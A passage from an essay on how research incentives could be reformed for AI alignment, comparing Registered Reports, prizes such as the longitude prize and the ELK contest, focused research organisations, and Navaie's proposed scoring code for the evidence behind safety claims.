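Researchers can exploit the promise of publication in Registered Reports by proposing simple studies that are certain to run smoothly, or by secretly running an experiment before submitting the plan for it. The format also works better for problems where researchers can specify an experiment in advance, as in psychology. An alignment theorist who is still looking for the right definition of deception has no analysis to register, so Registered Reports might strengthen the existing preference for testable questions over vague ones.

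### Prizes for a stated solution

A prize pays for results, not publications or promises. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The clockmaker John Harrison eventually built a timekeeper that was accurate enough, though he argued with the judges for years over whether it met the terms. This is rare evidence about progress on a central problem, since the prize was for solving the problem itself and Harrison largely did. But it is only one famous success, and Harrison also received smaller payments along the way, which worked more like grants.

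If a prize's target is badly chosen, a team can win without solving the problem that inspired the prize. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. A team won it in 2004, but the company that licensed the design did not fly its first commercial mission until 2023.

Twenty-six teams entered and are said to have spent over $100 million in total, an average of nearly $4 million each. If they had equal chances, each could expect only about $385,000 from the prize. Many must have also wanted publicity or future business, so it is hard to say how much of their effort was due to the prize money. Prizes also leave researchers to pay for the work themselves, which excludes most who depend on short grants.

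Alignment has had at least one relevant contest. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, offered up to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. Entrants had to get past specific counterexamples, so the judges could recognise a useful idea without waiting for a full solution. The contest drew many people to a problem that offers few easy results, but didn't solve it. Proposals could also win by answering the objections the judges had thought of, which may differ from the ones that matter.

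### Teams with one task and an end date

Some research needs a tool or dataset that would take dozens of people years to build and would bring them few papers. A focused research organisation is a nonprofit team that builds one such tool or dataset, usually within about five years, and then stops or hands over its work. Its engineers have salaries and a shared goal, so they don't each need a first-author paper. Convergent Research, an American nonprofit founded in 2021, helps start these teams. One of the teams, E11 Bio, is developing cheaper ways to map the connections between brain cells.

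The benefit depends on whether the team has chosen the real bottleneck. If a ten-year project spends six years tracing brain cells, a tool that makes tracing ten times faster cuts the total to 4.6 years. If tracing takes only one of the ten years, the same tool cuts the total to 9.1 years. The team could meet every milestone in both cases.

These organisations are too new to show how often they speed up a field. Their founders have to persuade a funder that the bottleneck matters, so they have the same reason to exaggerate its importance as anyone seeking a large grant. Near the end of its term, a team may claim to have found another bottleneck that needs the same staff so that its members can keep their jobs.

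OpenAI's alignment team, planned for four years, resembled this arrangement, but it depended on managers for computing power and lasted less than a year. A fixed term protects a team only if the team controls its money from the start. Alignment also may not have a bottleneck that a team could remove on schedule, since researchers still disagree about which part of the problem is central.

### Navaie's code for alignment research

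Navaie's proposed code concerns the evidence behind safety claims. It addresses the incentive to publish a promising result on one's own model and leave nobody time or reason to check it. A scorer gives a paper 0, 1 or 2 on each of eight principles. Navaie tried the code on eight well-known alignment papers and reported average scores for four research areas. Weighting those averages by the number of papers gives the following scores:

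| Principle | What a paper needs for full marks | Average, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Shares code, data and tests, or explains what it withholds | 0.63 |
| Full reporting | Includes failures, conflicts of interest and a way to correct errors | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Claims no more than the measurements support | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | Has outsiders test the central claim | 0.63 |
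| Care of materials | Keeps versions of data and code that others can cite and reuse | 0.38 |
| Red-teaming | Reports a structured attempt to break the result | 0.50 |
| Accounting for uncertainty | Lists assumptions, unknowns and remaining risks | 0 |
| Relevance to decisions | States what the result does and doesn't justify | 1.00 |

A second person scored three of the papers, and the two scorers agreed on 20 of 24 marks. That suggests other people could use the code, though 24 marks are very few and both scorers belonged to the project. Navaie chose the papers for breadth rather than at random, so the averages don't describe the field.

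The code also needs some corrections. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every area, but its published average is zero only for red-teaming papers and 0.75 to 1 in the other areas. Full reporting, which the summary discusses less, scored zero in every area. In the list of duties, the eighth principle covers habits that expose bias, but in the scoring guide it covers guidance to decision-makers.

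The requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher. An early theoretical paper only has to label its guesses, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that justifies releasing a system has to meet all eight principles. This spares theorists a lot of paperwork, but it gives a company a reason to describe a safety claim as exploratory.

Navaie expects people to game the code and proposes seven countermeasures:

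- random checks of the materials that papers promise;
- independent tests of important claims chosen by lottery;
- digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to files;
- a public place to report errors;
- a public record of anything withheld and why;
- minimum contents for red-team reports;
- disclosure of any special access to models or computing power.

Random checks deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. If checkers examine one claim in ten and catch every bad one they examine, a lab that gains 1 unit from a bad claim must lose more than 10 when caught. Even that may not be enough. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, careless labs took over despite huge penalties for failed replications, because some of them escaped checking. Testing a larger share of important claims would help, and Navaie suggests that funders reserve 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to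 refute prominent results.

If only one company adopted the code, it would take on burdens its rivals avoid, so Navaie wants conferences and funders to require it. Nobody has shown that the code changes research, and Navaie calls it a proposal and not "a validated intervention". He plans to compare papers that follow its practices with similar ones that don't, then run a trial at a conference, funder or laboratory. Those studies could show whether the code makes safety claims more reliable. They would also need to record which problems researchers choose, because a team can follow all eight of the code's principles while studying a question that has little to do with whether advanced AI systems will do what people intend.
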